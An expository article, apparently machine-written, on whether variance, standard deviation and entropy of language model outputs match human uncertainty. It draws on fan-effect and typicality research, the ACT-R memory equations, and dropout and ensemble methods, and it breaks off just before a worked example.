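# Variance and standard deviation of language model outputs as measures of human-like uncertainty

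## Two kinds of uncertainty and how they are compared

A language model is a program that predicts text, and the uncertainty of each prediction can be measured. People's uncertainty about a question can also be measured, by how long they take to answer, whether they change their minds, and how much they disagree with one another. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether models are uncertain where people are.

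Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* that variance and standard deviation, the common measures of a model's uncertainty, "may not tend to correlate well with human uncertainty" as revealed by the fan effect. The fan effect is the extra time people need to recognise or reject a fact when its parts also belong to many other facts. They called for more work on a measure of model uncertainty that is consistent with people's. Their claim is heavily hedged and compares only two statistics of model output with one human memory effect, so it leaves open how other pairings would fare. It also relies on an earlier experiment on a different memory effect, reported in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023).

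### Token probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

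$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the model's scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. These are token probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.

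The same model given the same text produces the same probabilities every time. Only the separate step that draws one token from the list is random. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw by dividing the scores by its value before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "cat" falls to about 0.50, and at a temperature of 0.5 it rises to about 0.86.

If someone runs the toy model a thousand times at a temperature of 1, "cat" will come up in roughly 66% of the runs. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, point out that repeated sampling with one prompt converges on the probabilities the model had already computed. For one-token answers, repetition therefore adds no new information. To find out how stable a model's answer is, a researcher has to reword the prompt or alter the model itself, for instance by making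 a dropout population, a set of copies that each have a different random selection of units switched off.

### Masked and causal models

Models differ in how much of a text they can use when they predict a token. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the proverb "The early bird catches the worm". A masked model is trained on text with some words blanked out, say "early" and "worm", and learns to fill each gap from all the remaining words, on both sides. A causal model uses only the words that came before, so it predicts "worm" from "The early bird catches the" and "early" from "The" alone.

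BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that appear often in this research, are masked (encoder-only) models. GPT-2, Llama and Mistral are causal (decoder-only) models. A finding about one design may not apply to the other. Nearly all large language models, including those behind present-day chatbots, are now causal, so a measure that worked only in masked models would have little practical use.

### Variance, standard deviation and entropy

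Suppose that five altered copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question, and that copy $i$ gives "yes" a probability of $p_i$. With $\mu$ for the mean of the $N$ values, the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is its square root:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)^2$$

Both describe spread, which can be taken across altered copies, repeated samples or reworded prompts. Entropy describes something else, namely how evenly a single distribution shares its probability among the possible outcomes $x$:

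$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of one bit when both outcomes are equally likely, and zero when one of them is certain. Two invented questions show how much the measures can differ. The last column gives the entropy of the average answer.

| Question | Probability of "yes" in five copies | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy |
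|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 1.00 bit |
| B | 0.90, 0.98, 0.82, 0.94, 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.47 bits |

On question A, every copy gives "yes" a probability close to 50%, with little variation between copies. On question B, all the copies favour "yes", but by varying margins. The standard deviation is four times higher for B, so it ranks B as more uncertain, while entropy ranks A as more uncertain. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, also ranks B first.

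Research papers sometimes use these names loosely. Moore, Watson and colleagues, for example, use "population variance" for a standard deviation across dropout copies. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't change rankings, because a square root preserves order, but it can change a correlation that depends on the actual values.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model has epistemic uncertainty when it lacks information that exists, and aleatoric uncertainty when the question has no single answer, so further knowledge would not remove the uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the aleatoric example of a fair coin flip, which no amount of extra training data would let a model predict with better than 50% accuracy. Ambiguous wording has a similar effect, as do questions on which human annotators disagree.

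A standard formula, set out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), uses a collection of models to separate the two:

$$\text{entropy of the average answer} = \text{average entropy of each model} + \text{disagreement between models}$$

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. In the table above, question A has one bit of entropy in total, of which less than a thousandth of a bit comes from disagreement between the copies. Question B has 0.47 bits, of which about 0.03 come from disagreement. By this measure, almost all the uncertainty about A comes from the question being open, while a small part of the uncertainty about B comes from missing knowledge.

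Variance splits in the same way, into the average variance within each model and the variance between the models' mean predictions. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes the between-model part as epistemic. The spread across altered copies measures exactly this part, which excludes any uncertainty that all the copies share.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the formulas imply. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a learner that has narrowed the possible models down to two, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models remain. They also note that in a conversation, the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question stops being irreducible as soon as the model can ask what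 the user meant.

Human hesitation is also hard to classify as either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. A person who is slow to confirm a well-learned fact still knows it, and the question has a definite answer. The ease of retrieval varies, and neither category was designed to describe that.

### Correlation and the threshold of 0.3

To compare a model with people, researchers take a set of questions, record one number for the model's uncertainty and one for people's on each, and correlate the two columns. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

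$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks instead of values, so it also detects a relation that rises steadily along a curve. Entropy and spread increase with uncertainty, while the probability of the chosen answer decreases, so a model whose uncertainty resembles people's will show a positive correlation with human uncertainty for entropy and spread and a negative one for probability.

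Several papers call a correlation "significant" when $|r|$ is 0.3 or more, citing a statistics textbook by Hinkle and colleagues. This threshold concerns the size of the effect, whereas statistical significance usually refers to a p-value, the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the two quantities were unrelated. The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. At the customary 5% level, a correlation of 0.3 falls just short of significance with 38 questions, the size of one survey set in this research, while a correlation of 0.04 is significant with 2,998 questions, the size of another.

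Statisticians also disagree about how strong a correlation of 0.3 is. One rule of thumb, reprinted in *The climate comfort assessment for tourism purposes in Borobudur Temple Indonesia*, labels correlations from 0.3 to 0.5 "low". *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen's bands, which label the same range "medium", though Cohen recommended them only for lack of a better basis. At a correlation of 0.3, a straight-line fit on one quantity accounts for 9% (0.3 squared) of the variance in the other. Roberts and colleagues (2024) use "significant" for effect size in one experiment and for p-values in the next, so readers have to check which test each use refers to.

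### Calibration and uncertainty alignment

Most research on model uncertainty aims for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rather than resemblance to people. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, explain how to estimate it by sorting the $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, finding the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size.

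$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Uncertainty alignment is the correlation, across questions, between a model's uncertainty and people's. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean matching human behaviour, which is narrower than the more common sense of an AI system behaving as its users or developers want.

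A model's uncertainty can be aligned with people's without being calibrated, and vice versa. For example, a model might be 90% confident on questions people find easy and 70% confident on questions they find hard, but right only 60% and 40% of the time. Its uncertainty rises where people's does, so it is aligned, but its calibration error is 0.30. Moore, Roberts and Watson found a real case of this in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, whose uncertainty followed people's on most entropy measures but was poorly calibrated. Conversely, a model trained mostly on chemistry might be 95% confident, and right 95% of the time, on chemistry questions that defeat most people, but 30% confident, and right 30% of the time, on questions about pop songs that everybody knows. That model would be perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty would run opposite to people's.

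Calibration has no meaning for questions of opinion because they have no correct answer. Uncertainty alignment is still meaningful for these questions, so some of the experiments use opinion surveys.

### Hesitation, inconsistency and disagreement

"Human uncertainty" can mean several things. One is a single person's hesitation, which psychologists usually measure by response time. Another is a single person's inconsistency, measured by whether their answer changes when they are asked the same question a month later. A third is disagreement within a group, measured by the entropy of its answers to one question. A 50–50 split has an entropy of one bit, and a 95–5 split has about 0.29. When questions differ in their number of options, researchers often divide the entropy by its largest possible value so that every score falls between zero and one.

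One of these quantities can be high while another is absent. If half of a group firmly believes that a tomato is a fruit and the other half firmly believes that it is a vegetable, disagreement is at its maximum, though nobody hesitates and nobody would answer differently next month. If the same people are asked whether a penguin is a bird, they may all pause before saying yes, showing hesitation without disagreement. Inconsistency is the hardest to measure, since a survey that asks each person each question only once cannot detect it.

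Researchers are wary of pairing human measures of uncertainty with model ones, such as response time with token probability, repeated questioning with repeated sampling, or a group of people with a dropout population. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knows how closely a dropout population approximates a group of humans, and cautioned in 2024 that token probabilities are not necessarily analogous to response times. Moore, Watson and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that a group of survey respondents is comparable with one model.

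The 2024 claim compares the spread of a model's outputs with human hesitation, since the fan effect concerns response time. Much of the later work uses disagreement among people instead, partly because, as Moore, Roberts and Watson explain, an individual's uncertainty is difficult to quantify reliably. A measure could track disagreement closely and still miss hesitation, so success in a survey experiment would not by itself refute Roberts and colleagues.

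## How memory effects reveal uncertainty in people

Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, reviewed a decade of work on the fan effect, beginning with the 1974 experiment that first showed it. Subjects memorised 26 sentences, each of which put a person in a location, such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three sentences, and this number is called its fan. The experiment used invented facts because real ones differ in too many uncontrolled ways. Subjects then answered questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until they could list every answer without a mistake.

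In the test, subjects saw one sentence at a time and pressed a key to show whether they had studied it. The unstudied sentences paired people and locations from the studied sentences in new combinations. Every word was familiar, so subjects could answer correctly only by remembering which person went with which location.

ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a lesson from the tutorial for a computer model of memory, gives the average response times in seconds.

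| Person fan | Studied, location fan 1 | Studied, location fan 2 | Studied, location fan 3 | Mean | New, location fan 1 | New, location fan 2 | New, location fan 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 | 1.167 | 1.153 | 1.144 | 1.197 | 1.250 | 1.262 | 1.236 |
| 2 | 1.174 | 1.198 | 1.233 | 1.202 | 1.221 | 1.356 | 1.471 | 1.349 |
| 3 | 1.222 | 1.222 | 1.357 | 1.267 | 1.264 | 1.291 | 1.465 | 1.340 |
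| Mean | 1.169 | 1.196 | 1.248 | 1.204 | 1.227 | 1.299 | 1.399 | 1.308 |

(The tutorial misprints the mean for studied sentences with a person fan of 3 as 1.357. The three times to the left of it average 1.267, which is also the figure in Anderson's review.)

Subjects took 1.111 seconds to recognise a sentence whose person and location appeared in no other sentence (1-1), and 1.357 seconds when both appeared in three sentences (3-3), though they had learned the facts equally well. Rejecting a new sentence took about a tenth of a second longer than accepting a studied one, and it also slowed as the fan (the number of studied sentences containing a given person or location) grew. The pattern has some noise. For instance, among new sentences with a location fan of 2, subjects were faster at a person fan of 3 than at 2.

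Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of material. In one that Anderson describes, subjects learned fantasy facts about famous people, such as that Napoleon was from India. The more fantasy facts they learned about a person, the longer they took to confirm true facts they had known for years. In another, subjects took longer to recognise drawn faces whose features also appeared in other faces. Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, replicated the effect in Dutch with 134 participants. They used multiple-choice training so that participants would not have to list all the facts about a word and notice how many there were. Average response time still rose from 1,815 to 1,877 milliseconds when one of the two fans went from 2 to 4.

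### From fan to delay

The usual explanation is spreading activation. Reading "lawyer" and "park" activates both concepts in memory, and activation spreads from each to the facts linked with it. A concept's activation is limited, so the more facts are linked with it, the less activation each fact receives and the longer it takes to retrieve.

ACT-R, the computer model that the tutorial teaches, turns this into three equations. Thomson, Harrison and colleagues, in *An Account of Interference in Associative Memory*, set out the version that Anderson and a colleague, Lynne Reder, published in 1999. The activation $A_i$ of fact $i$ is

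$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

Here $B_i$ reflects how recently and how often the person has used the fact. Each $j$ is a concept in the test sentence, $W_j$ is the share of attention it receives, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its link to the fact. That strength depends on how well the concept predicts the fact:

$$S_{ji} = S + \ln P(i\mid j) = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

$S$ is a constant that researchers fit to the data. The second step holds when all the facts about a concept are equally frequent, because each then has a probability of one divided by the fan. Finally, activation determines the response time:

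$$T = I + F e^{-A_i}$$

$I$ covers everything other than retrieval, mainly reading the words and pressing the key, and $F$ converts activation into seconds.

Take a studied sentence in which both fans are 2. The tutorial sets $B$ to 0, $S$ to 1.6 and $F$ to 0.63, divides attention equally between person and location, and allows 0.83 seconds for reading and responding. It also counts each concept as linked to itself, which adds one to every fan. Each link then has a strength of 1.6 − ln 3 = 0.501, and the activation is half of 0.501 plus half of 0.501, or 0.501 again. The predicted time is

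$$T = 0.83 + 0.63\,e^{-0.501} = 1.212 \text{ seconds}$$

Subjects took 1.198 seconds. The 1999 version, which uses the plain fan and other parameter values, gives 1.216 seconds. Across all 18 averages in the table, the tutorial's predictions correlate with the observed times at 0.864 and differ from them by about 49 milliseconds on average.

The equations also predict that a 2-2 sentence will be slower than a 1-3 sentence, although the fans add up to four in both. The predicted time rises with the sum of the fans' logarithms, which is the logarithm of their product, and the product is four for a 2-2 sentence but three for a 1-3 sentence. Studied 2-2 sentences took 10 milliseconds longer than the average of 1-3 and 3-1 sentences, and new ones took 93 milliseconds longer. The tutorial model predicts gaps of 22 and 7 milliseconds, so it gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the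 second gap.

Responses to new sentences are harder to explain because there is no stored fact to retrieve. Anderson proposed in 1983 that people wait and answer "no" if they find no match, and that they wait longer when the fan is high because a true match would also take longer to retrieve. In the tutorial model, a person retrieves a studied sentence that shares one word with the test sentence, notices that the other word doesn't match, and rejects the test sentence. Both accounts predict a fan effect for new sentences, but they differ on what a person is doing during the delay.

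### Fan, probability and entropy

The logarithm in the second equation is an entropy. If a concept appears in $n$ facts and each is equally likely to be the relevant one, the entropy of the facts given the concept is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{n} = \ln n$$

A fan of 1 gives zero entropy, a fan of 2 gives one bit, and a fan of 3 gives 1.58 bits. The strength of a link is therefore a constant minus the entropy that remains after the person reads the concept. A 2-2 sentence has two bits in total, and a 1-3 sentence has 1.58. People in this experiment therefore slow down as entropy rises.

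But the match depends on the facts being equally frequent. Otherwise they differ, because the equation uses the probability of the fact being tested, while entropy averages over all the facts. Anderson describes an experiment that separates the two, although its purpose was to compare fan with frequency. Subjects in one condition studied two facts about a lawyer, three times each per block. In the other, they studied four facts about a farmer, one of them three times and the rest once each. The lawyer's entropy is 1 bit and the farmer's is about 1.79 bits, but the farmer's frequent fact and each of the lawyer's facts have a probability of one half given the person. Subjects recognised these facts about equally fast, with little or no effect of fan. Frequency had a large effect on response time when the fan was the same.

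Unpublished work from the same laboratory showed that recognition speed depends on relative frequency. Subjects were slower to recognise a fact they had studied four times when they had studied its rival eight times rather than twice. The fact's probability is one third in the first case and two thirds in the second.

The human delay follows the probability of the right fact more closely than it follows entropy. The closest counterpart in a language model is the token probability of the correct answer, and entropy can substitute for it only when the alternatives are about equally likely. Nothing in the equations corresponds to a variance or a standard deviation.

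Link and colleagues extend the connection with language statistics. In the theory behind ACT-R, link strength is the logarithm of $P(i\mid j)/P(i)$, where the ratio measures how much more likely a fact becomes once the cue appears. Linguists call this logarithm pointwise mutual information and use it to measure how strongly two words go together. Some older language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it, approximate the same quantity when they compute the similarity of two words. A model trained only on text can therefore produce nearly the same measure of association as a memory model built to explain response times.

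### What people count as one fact

All of this assumes that memory stores each sentence as a separate fact. Radvansky and Zacks (1991), in *Mental Models and the Fan Effect*, found a case in which the number of facts made no difference. Their subjects learned sentences about objects in locations. There was a fan effect when one object was in several locations but none when several objects were in one location, even though the number of associations was the same.

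*Spatial Directions and Situation Model Organization* (Radvansky, 2009) explains the difference by whether people can combine the facts into one mental model. A person can store a plant, a clock and a bench in one hotel lobby as a single scene, and retrieving any of these facts means retrieving the whole scene. A plant that is in a hotel, a museum and an airport needs three scenes, which compete with each other. On this view, the delay grows with the number of scenes, not the number of facts.

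The view also predicts that people, objects and places will behave differently, and to some extent they do. People move around, so a learner can group sentences by person (a lawyer's day out) or by place (everyone in the park), and the difference between the two fans tends to disappear. The pattern found for objects reverses with very small places, such as telephone booths. Only one person fits into a booth at a time, so learners group the sentences by person, and the fan of the person slows them less than the fan of the place.

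The fan effect can disappear when the facts people learn fit together. *A fan effect in anaphor processing* cites experiments in which subjects read that a doctor visited a racetrack, looked over the odds and made a choice. These facts form one story, and they produced no fan effect. Anderson describes a similar result with three facts about a man called Marty, one of which (a damaged set of bagpipes) connected the other two. Anderson and Reder suspected that subjects in such experiments were only checking whether a sentence fitted the story, not searching memory for the exact sentence. They tested this by changing the new sentences. When a new sentence was unrelated to the story, subjects could rely on checking the fit, and the fan effect disappeared. When it fitted the story but subjects had never studied it about that person, they had to remember the exact sentences, and the fan effect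 was large.

Anderson and Reder (1999), in *Process, not representation*, used the same kind of argument against Radvansky. They held that the size of a fan effect depends on the retrieval process, whether or not people store the facts as situations, and that retrieval from a situation does slow down as the situation gains elements. In ACT-R, fan effects are unequal because concepts with larger attention weights $W_j$ have larger fan effects. Training can shift these weights. People show a larger fan effect for persons if they learn the sentences only by answering where each person is, and a larger one for places if they learn them only by answering who is in each place. Mental model theory predicts the opposite, because the dimension around which people organise the facts should have the smallest fan effect.

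That result supports ACT-R, though it doesn't fully explain the original finding. Radvansky and Zacks's sentences did not obviously direct attention to objects, so modellers using ACT-R have to infer the weights from the response times they are trying to explain. Both sides agree that competition between memories causes the delay, but they disagree about what competes. This matters to anyone using the fan effect as a measure of uncertainty, because counting how many sentences contain a word will predict human hesitation only if people store those sentences as separate memories.

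### Typicality

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published ratings of how well items represent their categories. Students scored items from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one, and they largely agreed. They rated a robin as an excellent example of a bird and a penguin as a poor one, although both are certainly birds. Rosch also found that hearing a category's name in advance sped up people's judgments that two pictures or words were the same if they showed a good example of the category, and slowed those judgments if they showed a poor one. Experiments from a few years earlier had found that people are slower to confirm that an unusual member belongs to its category.

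In 1989 Silber and Fisher argued that the fan effect is a special case of typicality. In terms of probability, flying and singing are good evidence that an animal is a bird. Swimming and eating fish are weaker evidence, because seals, otters and many other animals do the same. A penguin's features therefore have a high fan across categories, and each gives "bird" a low probability. Each sentence studied in Anderson's experiment is like a category with one member and two features, the person and the place. A "lawyer" who appears in three sentences is weak evidence for any one of them, much as swimming is weak evidence for "bird".

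Whether shared features slow people down probably depends on the question they are answering. Typical members of a category share most of their features with the other members, so if sharing always slowed people down, they would be slow to judge that a robin is a bird. Saying which bird has feathers requires choosing among thousands, but saying whether a thing with feathers is a bird requires no such choice, because every link from feathers leads to the same answer. Anderson's review includes evidence that the effect can reverse in this way. When Reder and Ross asked subjects whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied, instead of whether they had studied it, subjects answered faster if they had studied more facts on the same theme.

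Link and colleagues come closest to directly testing the middle ground between typicality and the fan effect. In their second experiment, participants learned where various people were, and no person or place appeared twice. The researchers built the fans from similar words, such as "admiral" and "colonel", which they chose with the help of language models trained on Dutch text. If similar words compete as repeated ones do, a person from a group of four similar words should be harder to remember than one from a group of two. The results from 97 participants matched this prediction, though the effect was small. Average response time rose from 1,854 milliseconds to 1,918 when the larger group was among the persons and to 1,904 when it was among the places, and accuracy fell from 93% to 92%. The data were four to seven times more likely under a model with a fan effect for studied sentences than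 under one without, compared with about 35 times in the experiment with repeated words. Similarity alone can evidently cause interference, but the experiment doesn't establish that typicality and the fan effect are the same thing, because participants didn't categorize anything.

### Whether a slow answer is an uncertain one

The 1974 experiment gives some reason to doubt that a slow answer is an uncertain one. Subjects had recalled every fact perfectly before the test, and they made few errors in it. Anderson attributes these errors to the pressure to be quick, because subjects typically corrected themselves as soon as they had pressed the wrong key. They seem to have known the answers, and on this reading the delay comes only from interference in retrieval.

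Practice also made people much faster at recognizing facts they could already recall. In another of Anderson's experiments, subjects learned sentences well enough to recall every one, then took recognition tests five days a week for five weeks, seeing each sentence 600 times. They got faster throughout, and their recognition times for sentences with and without shared words were both approaching 0.36 seconds, so with enough practice the fan effect would disappear.

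Knowing more can even make people faster, which the simple account does not predict. Subjects took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew many more facts about Kennedy. People can also be quick to say they don't know something. When Glucksberg and McCloskey asked whether John had a rifle, people who had learned nothing about it said "don't know" faster than those who had memorised the sentence "It is not known whether John has the rifle".

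Error rates, however, suggest that a higher fan does more than delay retrieval. If delay were the only effect, people with enough time should be just as accurate at a high fan as at a low one. In the Dutch replication, participants had no time limit, though the instructions asked for speed, and accuracy still fell from 83% when both fans were 2 to 78% or 79% when one of them was 4. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* treats it as well established that both errors and response times rise with fan. But some of these errors have other causes. The Dutch participants were trained less thoroughly than Anderson's, so they had probably forgotten or never learned some of the facts. And in the 1999 experiment that Thomson and colleagues modelled, people earned an extra point for every 100 milliseconds they finished under a 1.5-second limit, which rewarded them for answering before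 they were sure.

A better method is to control response time directly. In a 2012 study, Schneider and Anderson had people answer as soon as they received a signal, which came sometimes very soon after the sentence appeared and sometimes much later, to show how accuracy builds up over time. If a high fan causes only delay, accuracy should rise more slowly but end at the same level. If it leaves people less sure of the answer, accuracy should level off lower even when they have plenty of time. In older data on briefly studied material and a new experiment with well-learned material, a high fan slowed the rise, lowered the final level, or did both. Schneider and Anderson nevertheless explained the whole pattern with slow retrieval in ACT-R, since a weaker memory is less likely to be retrieved before the person has to answer. Their result rules out the idea that the fan affects only response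 time, but it does not show that people feel any doubt.

The oldest evidence that links response time to uncertainty comes from choices that need hardly any memory. In the 1950s William Hick and Ray Hyman had people respond to one of several signals, each with its own response. With equally likely signals, response time rose with the logarithm of their number. When Hyman made some signals likelier than others, average response time followed the entropy:

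$$T = a + bH$$

This relation became known as Hick's law. The fan effect looks similar, but in ACT-R's equations response time grows exponentially with entropy rather than linearly. When both concepts have an attention weight of one half, time grows with the square root of the product of their fans. The 1974 data aren't enough to tell which form is right. Across the nine averages for studied sentences, response time correlates at 0.87 with the combined entropy of the two concepts and at 0.90 with the square root of the product.

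Hick's law has a natural explanation in terms of uncertainty. Usher, Olami and McClelland (2002), in *Hick’s Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff*, model a choice as a race in which noisy evidence builds up for each option until one reaches a threshold. With more options, noise is more likely to push a wrong one over the threshold first, so a person has to raise the threshold and wait longer to stay equally accurate. In this model, the extra time reflects caution. But Schneider and Anderson showed in 2011 that ACT-R can also produce Hick's law, largely from interference between memories of which response goes with which signal, so the law that seemed to support the uncertainty reading of the fan effect may itself be a fan effect.

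Interference and uncertainty are linked in ACT-R, where activation represents the log odds that a fact will be needed, as Fisher, Fegley and colleagues explain in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*. According to *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory*, retrieval time at the default settings is one divided by those odds. A high fan makes each fact less probable given the cue, and this lower probability appears in behaviour as interference. Response time in a fan experiment can therefore be a fair measure of a person's uncertainty about which memory fits the cue, but a poor measure of whether they doubt the answer once they have retrieved it. Researchers need the first kind of uncertainty to compare people with a language model's token probabilities, as the later version of the experiment did.

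Even in that sense, the measure may fail for everyday concepts. Laboratory fans seldom exceed 4, whereas most people know hundreds of facts about their mother. Fisher and colleagues simulated much larger fans in a version of ACT-R that guesses when retrieval fails. Response times stayed between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds, while accuracy eventually settled at the level of guessing. If people behave like the simulation, their response times stop growing at large fans, where they are least likely to find the right fact. Testing this would take a long time because the number of sentences to learn grows with the square of the fan. Based on the simulation, participants would need to study for between 0.7 and 2.1 hours before the test for a fan of 25, and between 11 and 33 hours for a fan of 100.

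## How the spread of a model's outputs is computed

Computing a spread requires several outputs for the same question. A fixed model and prompt always give the same token probabilities, so researchers have to vary something between outputs. They can train several models, switch off parts of one model, reword the prompt, or draw several answers at random. The formula for the spread is the same in each case, but what the spread measures depends on what they varied.

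### Independently trained models

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended training five networks by default. They started each one from different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and shuffled the training examples differently for each. Their results were worse when they used an older method, which trains each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so researchers use the spread between their outputs to measure epistemic uncertainty.

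An ensemble of five models needs five full training runs, which Moore, Watson and colleagues call unworkable for current language models. A version that takes less computation trains several small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, on top of one unchanged model. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, still rate the computation required as high, because each adapter must be trained separately.

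### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, a random selection of units is off, which helps to prevent the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Normally all the units are on once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on and running the same input through the network many times. The prediction is the average of the outputs, and their variance measures the model's uncertainty. (For networks that predict a number instead of a probability, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance for noise in the data.)

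Gal and Ghahramani used Bayesian statistics to justify measuring the variance of a network's outputs across runs with dropout on. A Bayesian works out how probable every possible set of weights is given the training data, and averages the predictions over all of them, weighted by those probabilities. This distribution over weights, called the posterior, takes far too much computation to find for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting a simpler distribution, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero, as closely as possible to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. Each run with dropout on therefore uses weights drawn from an approximate posterior, and the variance across runs estimates how uncertain the weights are.

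In one example, a network trained on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii made a prediction for a date long after the last measurement. With dropout off, it gave an implausible value and no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the average prediction was also implausible, but the predictions varied enough between runs that a user would know not to trust the average.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues questioned the Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout. They argued that a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but researchers often choose the dropout rate without tuning it to the data. In that case, they thought it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Their own ensembles performed as well as Monte Carlo dropout or better.

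### Reworded prompts and hidden models

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and vary its input. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. A method called SPUQ paraphrases the prompt or inserts meaningless tokens, then measures how similar the answers are. Another method generates several clarifications of an ambiguous question and measures how much the resulting answers differ. A third varies the worked examples in the prompt.

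Roberts and colleagues considered this approach in 2023 and called it promising for models whose weights are not public. But they noted that each token has less influence on the output as the prompt gets longer, so a small change to the prompt has less effect.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Main cost | What researchers take the spread to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | Starting weights and order of training data | Ability to train the model | One training run per model | Epistemic uncertainty |
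| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | Weights | One run per copy | Uncertainty about the weights |
| Reworded prompts | Wording, added tokens or examples | Text output | One or more calls per wording | Ambiguity, or sensitivity to wording |
| Repeated sampling | The random draw of tokens | Text output | One call per sample | Consistency of the model's answers |

The choice of method often depends on the user's access to the model. Many commercial services return only text and hide the scores behind it, as Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Users of these services can't train the model, switch off its units or read its token probabilities, so they can't use the first two methods in the table or any measure that needs exact probabilities. They can still reword prompts and sample repeatedly,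 but they have to estimate each answer's probability from how often it appears.

### PopulationLM

Roberts and colleagues released PopulationLM in 2023 as an open-source tool for running psychology experiments on language models. They reasoned that a single model, like a single human subject, may be an outlier, so they used populations made of altered copies of one model. They decided against mixing different models because some behaviours emerge only in particular models, for example above a certain size, and a mixed group would obscure them.

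The tool first draws the masks, which list the units to switch off in each copy of the model. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each unit has a 10% chance of being off in a given copy. The copies share one set of weights, so a population of 50 needs 50 masks but only one stored model.

PopulationLM keeps its dropout masks and reuses them for every prompt. Monte Carlo dropout normally discards each mask after one run, so a difference between the outputs for two prompts could come from the prompts or from the masks. In PopulationLM, the copy of the model that receives a prompt about a robin also receives the one about a penguin, just as every participant in a psychology experiment might see every item. Researchers can therefore compare each copy's outputs across prompts, using statistical tests for paired data. Roberts and colleagues call this stratified Monte Carlo dropout. Moore, Watson and colleagues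 instead generated 30 new copies for every question, so they could compute a spread for each question but could not compare the same copy across questions.

Next, the researcher runs the prompt through every copy and records the probability each assigns to one target token. The target was the category name, such as "bird", in the typicality experiment, and "present" or "absent" in the fan effect experiment.

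The last step is to summarise the copies' probabilities. In this invented example, five copies give the probability of "bird" after prompts about two animals:

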